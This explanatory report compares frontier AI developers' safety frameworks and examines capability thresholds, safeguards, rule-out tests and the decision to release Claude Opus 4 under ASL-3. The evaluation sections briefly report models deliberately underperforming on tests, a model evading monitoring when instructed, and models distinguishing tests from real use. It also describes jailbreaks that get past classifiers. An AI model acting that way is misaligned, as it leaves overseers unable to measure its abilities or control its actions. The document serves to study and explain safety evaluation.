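# "Cannot rule out" as a release decision rule in frontier AI model documentation

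## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the documents that report them

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards target misuse of the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers' earlier promises help explain why they acted on gaps in their own evidence.

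### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Most of these commitments are still voluntary, though California and the European Union now have legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) covers those requirements in a separate document and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

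The commitments have an if-then form. If a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the developer puts certain safeguards in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training it further. This lets developers avoid expensive, restrictive safeguards on weak models and add them only when a model is dangerous enough to need them. But somebody has to establish whether the model has reached the threshold, and an if-then rule alone doesn't cover the case where nobody can tell. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act in that case as though the model had crossed the threshold.

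### What the thresholds describe

The definitions come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from its successor, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In plain words they come to this:

| Threshold | Developer | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Anthropic, 2025 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background (say, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it |
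| CBRN-4 | Anthropic, 2025 | Substantially strengthen the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts |
| AI R&D-4 | Anthropic, 2025 | Do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| CB-1 | Anthropic, 2026 | Give people with a basic technical background significant help with known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
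| CB-2 | Anthropic, 2026 | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon |
| High, biological and chemical | OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Critical, biological and chemical | OpenAI | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
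| High, cybersecurity | OpenAI | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities |
| Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Google | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |

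The lower weapons threshold concerns known weapons reaching many more people, while the upper one concerns new weapons or help to people who are already dangerous. Anthropic's benchmark for harm at CB-2 is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and it envisions a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

Most of the weapons definitions are based on what a model adds to what people could do without it, but developers use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic (for CB-2) with the best AI models of 2023, and Google with a world without generative AI. Two developers could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still classify it differently.

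The AI R&D-4 threshold exists because a model that does AI research could bring on every other danger sooner. Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces it with a much higher threshold, which is met if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation.

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold a little below each one to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google must analyze it more closely and draw up a response plan. If the analysis shows that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

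### What the safeguards do, and what they cost

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of deployment and security safeguards that Anthropic first activated for Claude Opus 4. Earlier models had ASL-2 safeguards, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft.

The most visible part of ASL-3 is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan the user's messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related exchanges. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described a classifier that updates its score as each piece of the answer appears, instead of scoring only the finished answer. Anthropic aims to block extended help that would guide someone through a weapons project, but does not try to stop the model from giving single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

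Slower monitoring follows the filter. Under the 2024 plan, a cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently get past the safeguards. When someone finds one, the company can generate many similar attacks and train a new classifier on them.

Security controls protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any filter. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives staff more time to notice a theft because the files are very large. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take more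 than a day to copy out. ASL-3 security is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. A revision effective on 14 May 2025 also removed sophisticated insiders from its scope.

OpenAI's safeguards for a model with High capability use similar components: refusal training, monitoring, account bans, restricted access for trusted users, and security controls. For a model with Critical capability, the obligations start earlier, during development. OpenAI applied such controls in August 2026 to Astra, then an unreleased model. The company isolated test environments, strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

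None of this is free. Users pay in false alarms. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no evident link to cybersecurity. Developers pay in computing power, staff and time. Anthropic called the overhead of its classifiers moderate, and expected the ASL-3 security standard to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or related jobs. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring all of the released model's tool use for misaligned behaviour came at "significant compute cost". A developer that applies safeguards to a model that may not need them is therefore giving something up, which is some reason to take the decision seriously as a decision. (It also had something to gain. Anthropic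 said that moving early let it practise on the protections before it needed them.)

### How developers test for a threshold

Developers rely on proxies to test whether a model has reached a bioweapons threshold, because nobody can run the direct test of giving novices the model and seeing whether they end up with a weapon.

The proxy that takes the least effort to run is a set of questions or tasks that can be scored automatically. OpenAI runs such tests on every model its framework covers, and decides in advance what score would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. Its biological test set covers the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, including questions on topics like troubleshooting laboratory work.

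In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model and judge whether its advice would advance a weapons project. They can notice when a plausible answer would fail in the laboratory, which an automatic score may miss. But there are few such specialists. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 Anthropic model, and estimated that the expert and non-expert red-teaming behind the company's CB-2 decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, with just three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

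In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. This test fits the wording of the weapons thresholds best, because they describe what a model adds. It is slower and more expensive than a question set, and the task is still a stand-in for the real one.

All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer, or that has no access to tools, will look weaker than it is. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required tests on versions without safety training, with at least basic fine-tuning (a short further round of training) to reduce refusals and improve tool use. It also required testers to allow for whatever else a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI has similar requirements and still treats any one-off result as "a lower bound,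 rather than a ceiling".

Allowing several attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used this technique, known as best-of-N, although it judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low.

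### Why low and high scores support different conclusions

Many of the tests are rule-out evaluations, which are easier than the threshold itself. Under its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A model that cannot do those tasks surely cannot replace a researcher. But passing the tests does not show that a model has reached the threshold, because it might do tasks of that length and still be unable to do a researcher's job.

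Some invented numbers show how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose testers start with a 10% belief that a model has reached the threshold. A model that has reached it would pass the easier test 95% of the time, and a model that has not would pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, a fail lowers the testers' belief to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to about 17%. A fail therefore nearly rules out that the model has reached the threshold, but a pass mainly shows that the testers need a harder test.

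Poor elicitation weakens low scores in particular as evidence. If a model at the threshold fails a poorly run test 40% of the time, and a model below it fails 70% of the time, then a fail leaves about a 6% probability that the model is at the threshold, instead of 1%. A model may also score low because it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers instructed it to evade monitoring, though this is not evidence that it did so in its ordinary capability tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, which makes any low score a little harder to trust.

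A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule anything out. In the example above, if models below the threshold improved until they too passed 95% of the time, the estimate would stay at 10% whether the model passed or failed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the benchmark could not measure further improvement. OpenAI, which also worried about contamination (test material leaking into training data), built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Anthropic's best task-based tests for AI research had also saturated by August 2026, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

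A model can saturate a test and still be below the threshold, but the test is then no longer evidence that it is. To find that a model has crossed the threshold, a developer needs evidence from something closer to the real task. Such evidence can be gathered for hacking and AI research, but there is no equivalent for biological weapons. Security experts can test whether a model breaks into a hardened browser in a closed environment. For AI research, Google can look at how much its models speed up its own work, and it reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put in much more effort than it does.

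### Who decides, and where the decision appears

In every case, the company that built the model decides whether to release it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the argument succeeded. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

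At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Google's framework leaves external releases to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying the people involved.

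The public mostly learns of these decisions from the system card, a document published with a model to report its tests and the release decision. (Google calls its version a model card.) OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations and its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. A company can also revise a card after release, as OpenAI (2026) did when it added notes to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 and 29 September, weeks after the launch. Since 2026 Anthropic has put part of its argument in separate, periodic assessments of risk across its models, such as its August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), so readers may need both documents to see the company's full case for a given model.

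## How failing to exclude a threshold triggers safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Under that version, the company had to add safeguards whenever it failed to show that a model was far enough below a threshold to do without them, even if it had not found the model dangerous.

### Anthropic's rule, step by step

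The procedure begins with a check, which takes fairly little work, on whether a new model differs enough from the last fully tested one to need full testing itself. Anthropic calls a model "notably more capable" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, measured on automated tests in the risky domains. Effective Compute expresses a performance gain as the extra training compute that would have produced it, so a model meets this condition if it improves on its predecessor by as much as quadrupling the training compute would have. The second is six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, which count regardless of the model's scores because Anthropic had no good way to measure what they add. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a full assessment at their discretion. A model that falls short of the "notably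 more capable" standard, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 later did, needs no further testing under the policy.

In the full assessment, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even if outsiders improve it after release with widely accessible techniques. It may ignore only "surprising advances". Anthropic included this margin because someone might fine-tune the model through Anthropic's products, or steal it, in the months after testing.

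This required showing has four parts: threat models, evaluations, elicitation and forecasting.

Anthropic must make a compelling case that its threat models cover the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, including who would act, how, and what they would need from the model. It must also argue that no untested route carries substantial risk. That claim is hard to support because it covers routes that nobody at the company has thought of.

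The evaluations must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic has to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's ability rather than a badly designed test. It also has to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model. Staff then informally forecast how much the scores will rise before the next full round of testing. A model that is safe at release might therefore still fail to meet these requirements, because Anthropic expects people to get better results from it within months.

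Anthropic's showing requires all four parts, so it can fail because the model is strong, because the tests are weak, or because nobody can explain a result. In each case, Anthropic will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

In practice, this means upgrading to the safeguards that the particular threshold requires. CBRN-3 requires the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. AI R&D-4 requires the security standard and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic must also run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. This assessment uses the same procedure, so Anthropic must again make an affirmative case, this time about a higher threshold.

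A developer can therefore apply one level as a precaution only if it can rule out the level above. In May 2025, Anthropic had not yet written out the ASL-4 standards and had only promised more detail in a future update. If the follow-up assessment had failed to rule out ASL-4, Anthropic would have had no finished set of safeguards to upgrade to.

### The middle state in footnote 9

A simple if-then commitment covers two states, one in which the model is below the threshold and one in which it has reached it. Anthropic described a third state in footnote 9 of the policy. There might be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, but the company is still "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction" and so puts the safeguards in place.

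The period of uncertainty can be substantial because models can pass the easier rule-out tests well before they reach the threshold. It lasts until someone builds a harder test that a model fails, or until a model clearly demonstrates the dangerous capability. For biological weapons, that could take a long time because nobody can run the direct test.

The phrase "to our satisfaction" means that Anthropic itself decides whether a threshold has been excluded. If it decides that the threshold hasn't been, the main text requires the safeguards, but the policy gives no probability at which Anthropic must reach that decision.

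### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had a different rule. Anthropic planned to use evaluations specified in advance, and a model that crossed an evaluation's trigger would set off the response. For dangerous autonomy, for instance, the trigger was passing at least half of a set of tasks. The policy also set numbers for the safety buffer (sixfold) and the share of compute to spend on elicitation (1%), among others.

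In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with the affirmative case. It said that tests fixed in advance might miss new dangers or be overly conservative compared with the threshold that mattered, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for board approval beforehand to be practical. It also judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the numerical buffer should be. The same revision lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

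The revision changed what happens when the evidence is poor. With a fixed test, a model that stays under the trigger gets no extra safeguards, even if the test was bad. Because the revision calls for an affirmative case instead, a bad test now counts against release under the old safeguards, and uncertainty alone can trigger stronger ones.

Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced a limit that outsiders could check with the judgment of two executives, at a company with a strong commercial reason to release its models. An outsider who learns a model's score can check whether the company kept to a limit of "half the tasks", but the company can decide what counts as "sufficiently far" after it has seen the results.

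There are reasonable replies to this objection. The 2023 policy didn't fully specify its tests either, and it let Anthropic decide afterwards that a test had been too conservative. Under the newer policy, executives can't simply declare a model safe, because staff must first write a report that makes the case. These replies reduce the contrast between the two policies, but they don't give outsiders a new way to check a decision that a model is safe. The objection is weaker when Anthropic applies safeguards because it can't rule out a threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4. A company has little reason to invent doubts that cost it money, though it may like the reputation for caution. Outside checking is most needed when Anthropic found its own case convincing and added no safeguards.

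Anthropic made two smaller revisions to the policy before releasing Claude Opus 4. In March 2025 it added CBRN-4 and split its AI research threshold into two levels, which gave the follow-up assessment definite thresholds to exclude. It also dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, and instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The May revision narrowed the security standard, and its change log lists no change to the rule that failing to exclude a threshold triggers safeguards. That rule lasted until Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

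### How OpenAI and Google handle the same uncertainty

OpenAI and Google also act before they are certain, but their frameworks put the burden of proof in different places.

| Framework | What must happen before safeguards are mandatory | What follows if the evidence is inconclusive | Duty or option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic fails to show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Anthropic applies the safeguards and checks the next threshold | Duty, though Anthropic judges its own showing |
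| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI determines that the model has reached the threshold | Advisers may ask for deeper research; work on safeguards begins if the model looks likely to cross | Mostly an option at High, closer to a duty at Critical |
| Google, 2026 | Google's assessment indicates that the model has reached the level | An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan | Duty to analyse and plan; some choice about safeguards |

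OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. Its Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed the threshold, determine that it hasn't, or recommend a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the automated scores stay below the levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. None of these outcomes is equivalent to failing to rule out a threshold under Anthropic's policy. If the group can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, it may ask for more research, but the framework doesn't state what should happen if that research is also inconclusive.

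OpenAI does lean towards caution in places. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company will start work on safeguards before formally deciding whether it has. However, OpenAI could release the model with those safeguards unfinished without breaking this commitment, which covers only preparation. For models that may deliberately underperform in tests, OpenAI suggests either better elicitation or a "conservative upper bound" on what they can do. Using an upper bound is close to Anthropic's approach, because uncertainty about the model becomes a reason to treat it as more capable.

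The language is firmer at the Critical level, where OpenAI requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" it. This wording mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called it "erring on the side of caution", which sounds more like a choice. The framework's text supports either reading. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "forecasted to reach", but a company that has just seen a model's scores jump could reasonably make that forecast.

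Google requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and expects most such plans to centre on safeguards. If the assessment "indicates" that the model has reached no tracked or critical level, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and release. It doesn't specify what an assessment must contain to indicate this, or how to handle an inconclusive one.

In the September 2025 version, Google suggested that it might respond to an alert by doing more capability assessments if the model was still quite distant from the level. By April 2026, Google suggested that it might update the alert threshold instead, provided the risks also remained acceptable. That may be sensible if the old threshold triggered alerts too early, but it also means that Google could respond to an alert by making the threshold less sensitive and adding no new safeguards.

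Google includes uncertainty in the definition of one threshold. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds meant to catch significant but less than severe risks. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A failure to exclude this harm therefore counts as reaching the threshold, and it obliges Google to assess the remaining risk periodically and to add safeguards to internal use if it judges that risk unacceptable.

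### The break-even probability

None of the three companies gives a formula for deciding under this kind of uncertainty, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, and let *L* be the expected loss if the model is over it and has no safeguards. *L* accounts for the chance that nobody misuses the model, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with a loss of a million units gives an *L* of 1,000. Let *r* be the share of that expected loss that safeguards prevent, and let *C* be the cost of the safeguards.

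Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, it is *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C*. The safeguards are worth having if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

*p* · *r* · *L* > *C*.

The break-even probability is therefore *C* / (*rL*). If *L* = 1,000, *r* = 0.8 and *C* = 10, it is 10 / 800, or 1.25%.

At *p* = 5%, the safeguards cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of 40. At *p* = 90%, they cost the same and prevent an expected loss of 720. They are worth applying in both cases, so a developer who can only place *p* somewhere between 5% and 90% doesn't need a more precise estimate before acting. Only a test result that brought *p* below 1.25% would change the decision.

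That is a demanding standard for a test. In the earlier example of a rule-out evaluation, testers began with a 10% probability that the model had reached the threshold. A failing score on a well-run test lowered that to about 1.1%, just low enough to release the model without the safeguards. The same failing score on a badly elicited version lowered it only to about 6%, which is far too high.

By contrast, a developer who waits for proof adds safeguards only when *p* is at least 90%. At *p* = 60%, this developer accepts an expected loss of 600, when safeguards would have reduced the total to 130, including their cost. Waiting for 90% would be justified only if the safeguards cost 720, nearly three quarters of the loss they guard against.

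A developer can be wrong about almost every model it designates and still be following the better rule. Suppose it releases a hundred models, each with a 5% chance of being over the threshold. Safeguarding all of them costs 1,000 in total. About 95 of the models don't need the protection, but for the five or so that do, the safeguards prevent 4,000 of the 5,000 in expected loss. Waiting for proof would avoid the 95 unnecessary upgrades but leave the five dangerous models unprotected. So showing that a particular designation was probably unnecessary is not enough to show that it was a mistake.

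The formula does not quite match Anthropic's text. Under the policy, a developer must show that the model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold. In ordinary speech a 5% chance is unlikely, so with these numbers a developer could honestly meet that requirement at four times the break-even probability. If *L* were a million, break-even would fall to about one in 80,000, and no capability test in use could support such a strong claim. Taken literally, the argument would then require safeguards on nearly every model. A developer has to set a cutoff, and words like "sufficiently" let the company choose it.

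### Why the burden of proof matters

The calculation takes *p* as given, but the developer designs the tests that produce it, pays for them and decides how hard to try. This is a separate argument for making the developer prove safety.

If safeguards are required only after danger is proven, a developer that tests carelessly finds little and can release without extra protection, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Under Anthropic's rule, careless testing should cause the evaluation and elicitation parts of the showing to fail, and the developer then has to apply the safeguards. The developer is also best able to produce the evidence, because it holds the model's weights and can test a version without safety training, which outsiders usually cannot.

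Anthropic has to argue only that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, which answers the objection that nobody can prove a negative. Under the same policy, it had found ASL-2 adequate for its earlier models. A more serious objection is that the incentive works only if whoever judges the case will reject a bad one. At Anthropic, two executives judge the case, and the staff and outside experts who comment on it cannot veto their decision.

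### If safeguards are missing, expensive or ineffective

The break-even argument rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the developer has safeguards ready, the safeguards work, and they cost little compared with the loss.

If no adequate safeguards exist, the developer must choose between withholding the model and releasing it unprotected. Withholding it prevents the whole loss from release but gives up the model's value, which may be large. If that value is 300, withholding is worthwhile only when *p* is above 30%, so estimates of 5% and 90% lead to opposite decisions and it matters which is right. Being unable to rule out a threshold is a good reason to switch on an existing filter, but a much weaker reason to withhold a valuable model unless the possible loss is enormous.

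The policies are stricter than the "cannot rule out" formula alone would be. If Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard, it must restrict deployment and further scaling, even if the original designation was only precautionary. It can use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending a risky topic to a weaker model. If those measures are not possible, it must withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it cannot secure them. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely.

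OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify them. A precautionary rule at that level could therefore require OpenAI to stop work on a model that might turn out to be harmless, which makes it a much bigger commitment than the same rule one level down.

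With the other numbers unchanged, *C* could rise from 10 to 40 before safeguards stopped being worthwhile at *p* = 5%. But the real costs can be high. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of an earlier security incident. Costs like these recur with every model that keeps the designation, whereas a developer can pay for much of the testing once. *C* should include these recurring costs and the effect on legitimate users whom the safeguards turn away.

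Effectiveness, *r*, is the hardest of the three to measure. In the example, safeguards that prevent a fifth of the loss just break even at *p* = 5%, and less effective ones don't. A developer can't read *r* off a refusal test, because it depends on all the safeguards together, including monitoring and account bans that can stop an attacker who keeps trying. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests. If an attacker's attempts were independent and nothing else intervened, at least one of ten attempts would still succeed about 59% of the time. Overestimating *r* does further harm if it leads the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

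Other companies' models also affect *r*. If another company offers an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so safeguards on the first model prevent much less harm. If *r* falls to 0.1, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and a precautionary designation at 5% is no longer worthwhile.

All three developers let competitors' safeguards influence their own decisions. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, and said it would then press the US government to act. Google considers the protections on comparable public models when it decides whether a release adds much risk. Each company could cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and all of them could end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone. OpenAI tries to prevent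 this by setting conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

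## The first designations and the test results behind them

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, because it could rule out CBRN-3 for that model. Both models took the same biology tests, so their scores are the best guide to which results allowed Anthropic to rule out CBRN-3 and which did not.

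### How Anthropic tested the two models

Staff tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training. One internal team compiled every snapshot's scores into a report, and a second team criticised it before the two executives decided. The executives saw more evidence than the public can, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) mainly gives results for the released versions and the company kept some thresholds and results private as too sensitive.

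Most of the published evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK and US government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level findings.

The test closest to the wording of the threshold was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July 2025, lists one only for Anthropic.

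The control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. Uplift, the assisted score divided by the control score, was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8× or less acceptable, and thought that 5× or more (or a raw gain of 0.8) would create significant additional risk. Both models were within the acceptable range and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic still judged the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

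With groups this small, that caution was reasonable. Anthropic reported ±13 percentage points on both the control average and the Opus 4 average. If those figures are the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the true uplift from Opus 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the range is about 1.4× to 4.4×. Both ranges include values well above 2.8×. For Sonnet 4, the range is about 1.2× to 2.5× under the first interpretation, which is entirely below 2.8×, and about 1× to 3× under the second, which extends above it.

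No model could have reached the upper mark in this trial, because the control group averaged 25%. Even if every assisted participant had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4× and the raw gain 0.75. Anthropic describes uplift trials as the typical way to establish that a model has crossed a threshold, but this trial could only help show that a model had not crossed it.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days testing whether the models could help with weapons development. Anthropic asked them to judge, without a numerical threshold, whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, and that Sonnet 4 had improved somewhat but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

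### Which results fell on which side

Staff could run the remaining ASL-3 tests on the models without human participants. In the two long virology tasks, the model had to work through a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols. Anthropic counted the best of five attempts. A score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% would indicate it, and anything in between would call for more evaluation.

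| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53×, acceptable | 1.70×, acceptable |
| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83%, over the upper mark | 55%, in between |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72%, in between | 63.5%, in between |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
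| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions, below | 17 questions, below |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory skills) | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close on three parts |

Anthropic's two decisions do not follow from the marks alone, and a reader who only counted passes and fails might have cleared Opus 4. Opus 4 exceeded an upper mark on one virology task by three points. It also exceeded one on a set of virology questions, but Anthropic considered that set saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

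Sonnet 4 did not clearly pass its rule-out tests either. It scored above 50% on both virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic had said it would need more evidence. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the *rule-in* threshold, which is not the same as being below the rule-out threshold. The uplift trial and the assessment by Deloitte's experts can fairly be counted as the further evidence, but the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so its 1.70× result may be too low. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision.

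The main difference between the models was how much they improved on Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. On Deloitte's updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53×, so Sonnet 4 added little and Opus 4 added a lot. Several outside testers also reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". Comparing models is a sensible way to use noisy tests, because the same flaws affect both results. But clearing Sonnet 4 because it added little was only as safe as clearing Sonnet 3.7 had been.

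Epoch AI asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the tests supported the decision to activate ASL-3. The tests supported Anthropic's inability to rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, though they didn't establish that it was. The trial result was close to its limit, and one of the harder tasks had produced a score in the range that Anthropic associated with real danger.

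Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, the level above, and its evidence for that was thinner. One expert spent two days exploring weapon design with versions of the model and found them about as helpful as Sonnet 3.7. The models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic discounted some high scores on the other two because models could find answers in the published literature. In a test of creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence because nobody knew what score would be worrying. The results were consistent, and Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from the ASL-4 threshold.

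Anthropic cleared Opus 4 on AI research even though the model had exceeded the limit on one of the rule-out tests. The model succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) to remove near-duplicates from a data file, and the limit was 20%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and relied on others. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 harder software problems, less than half, and every researcher in an internal survey agreed that it couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job. Exceeding the limit on a rule-out test therefore did not automatically lead to a designation when Anthropic had more direct evidence.

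### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

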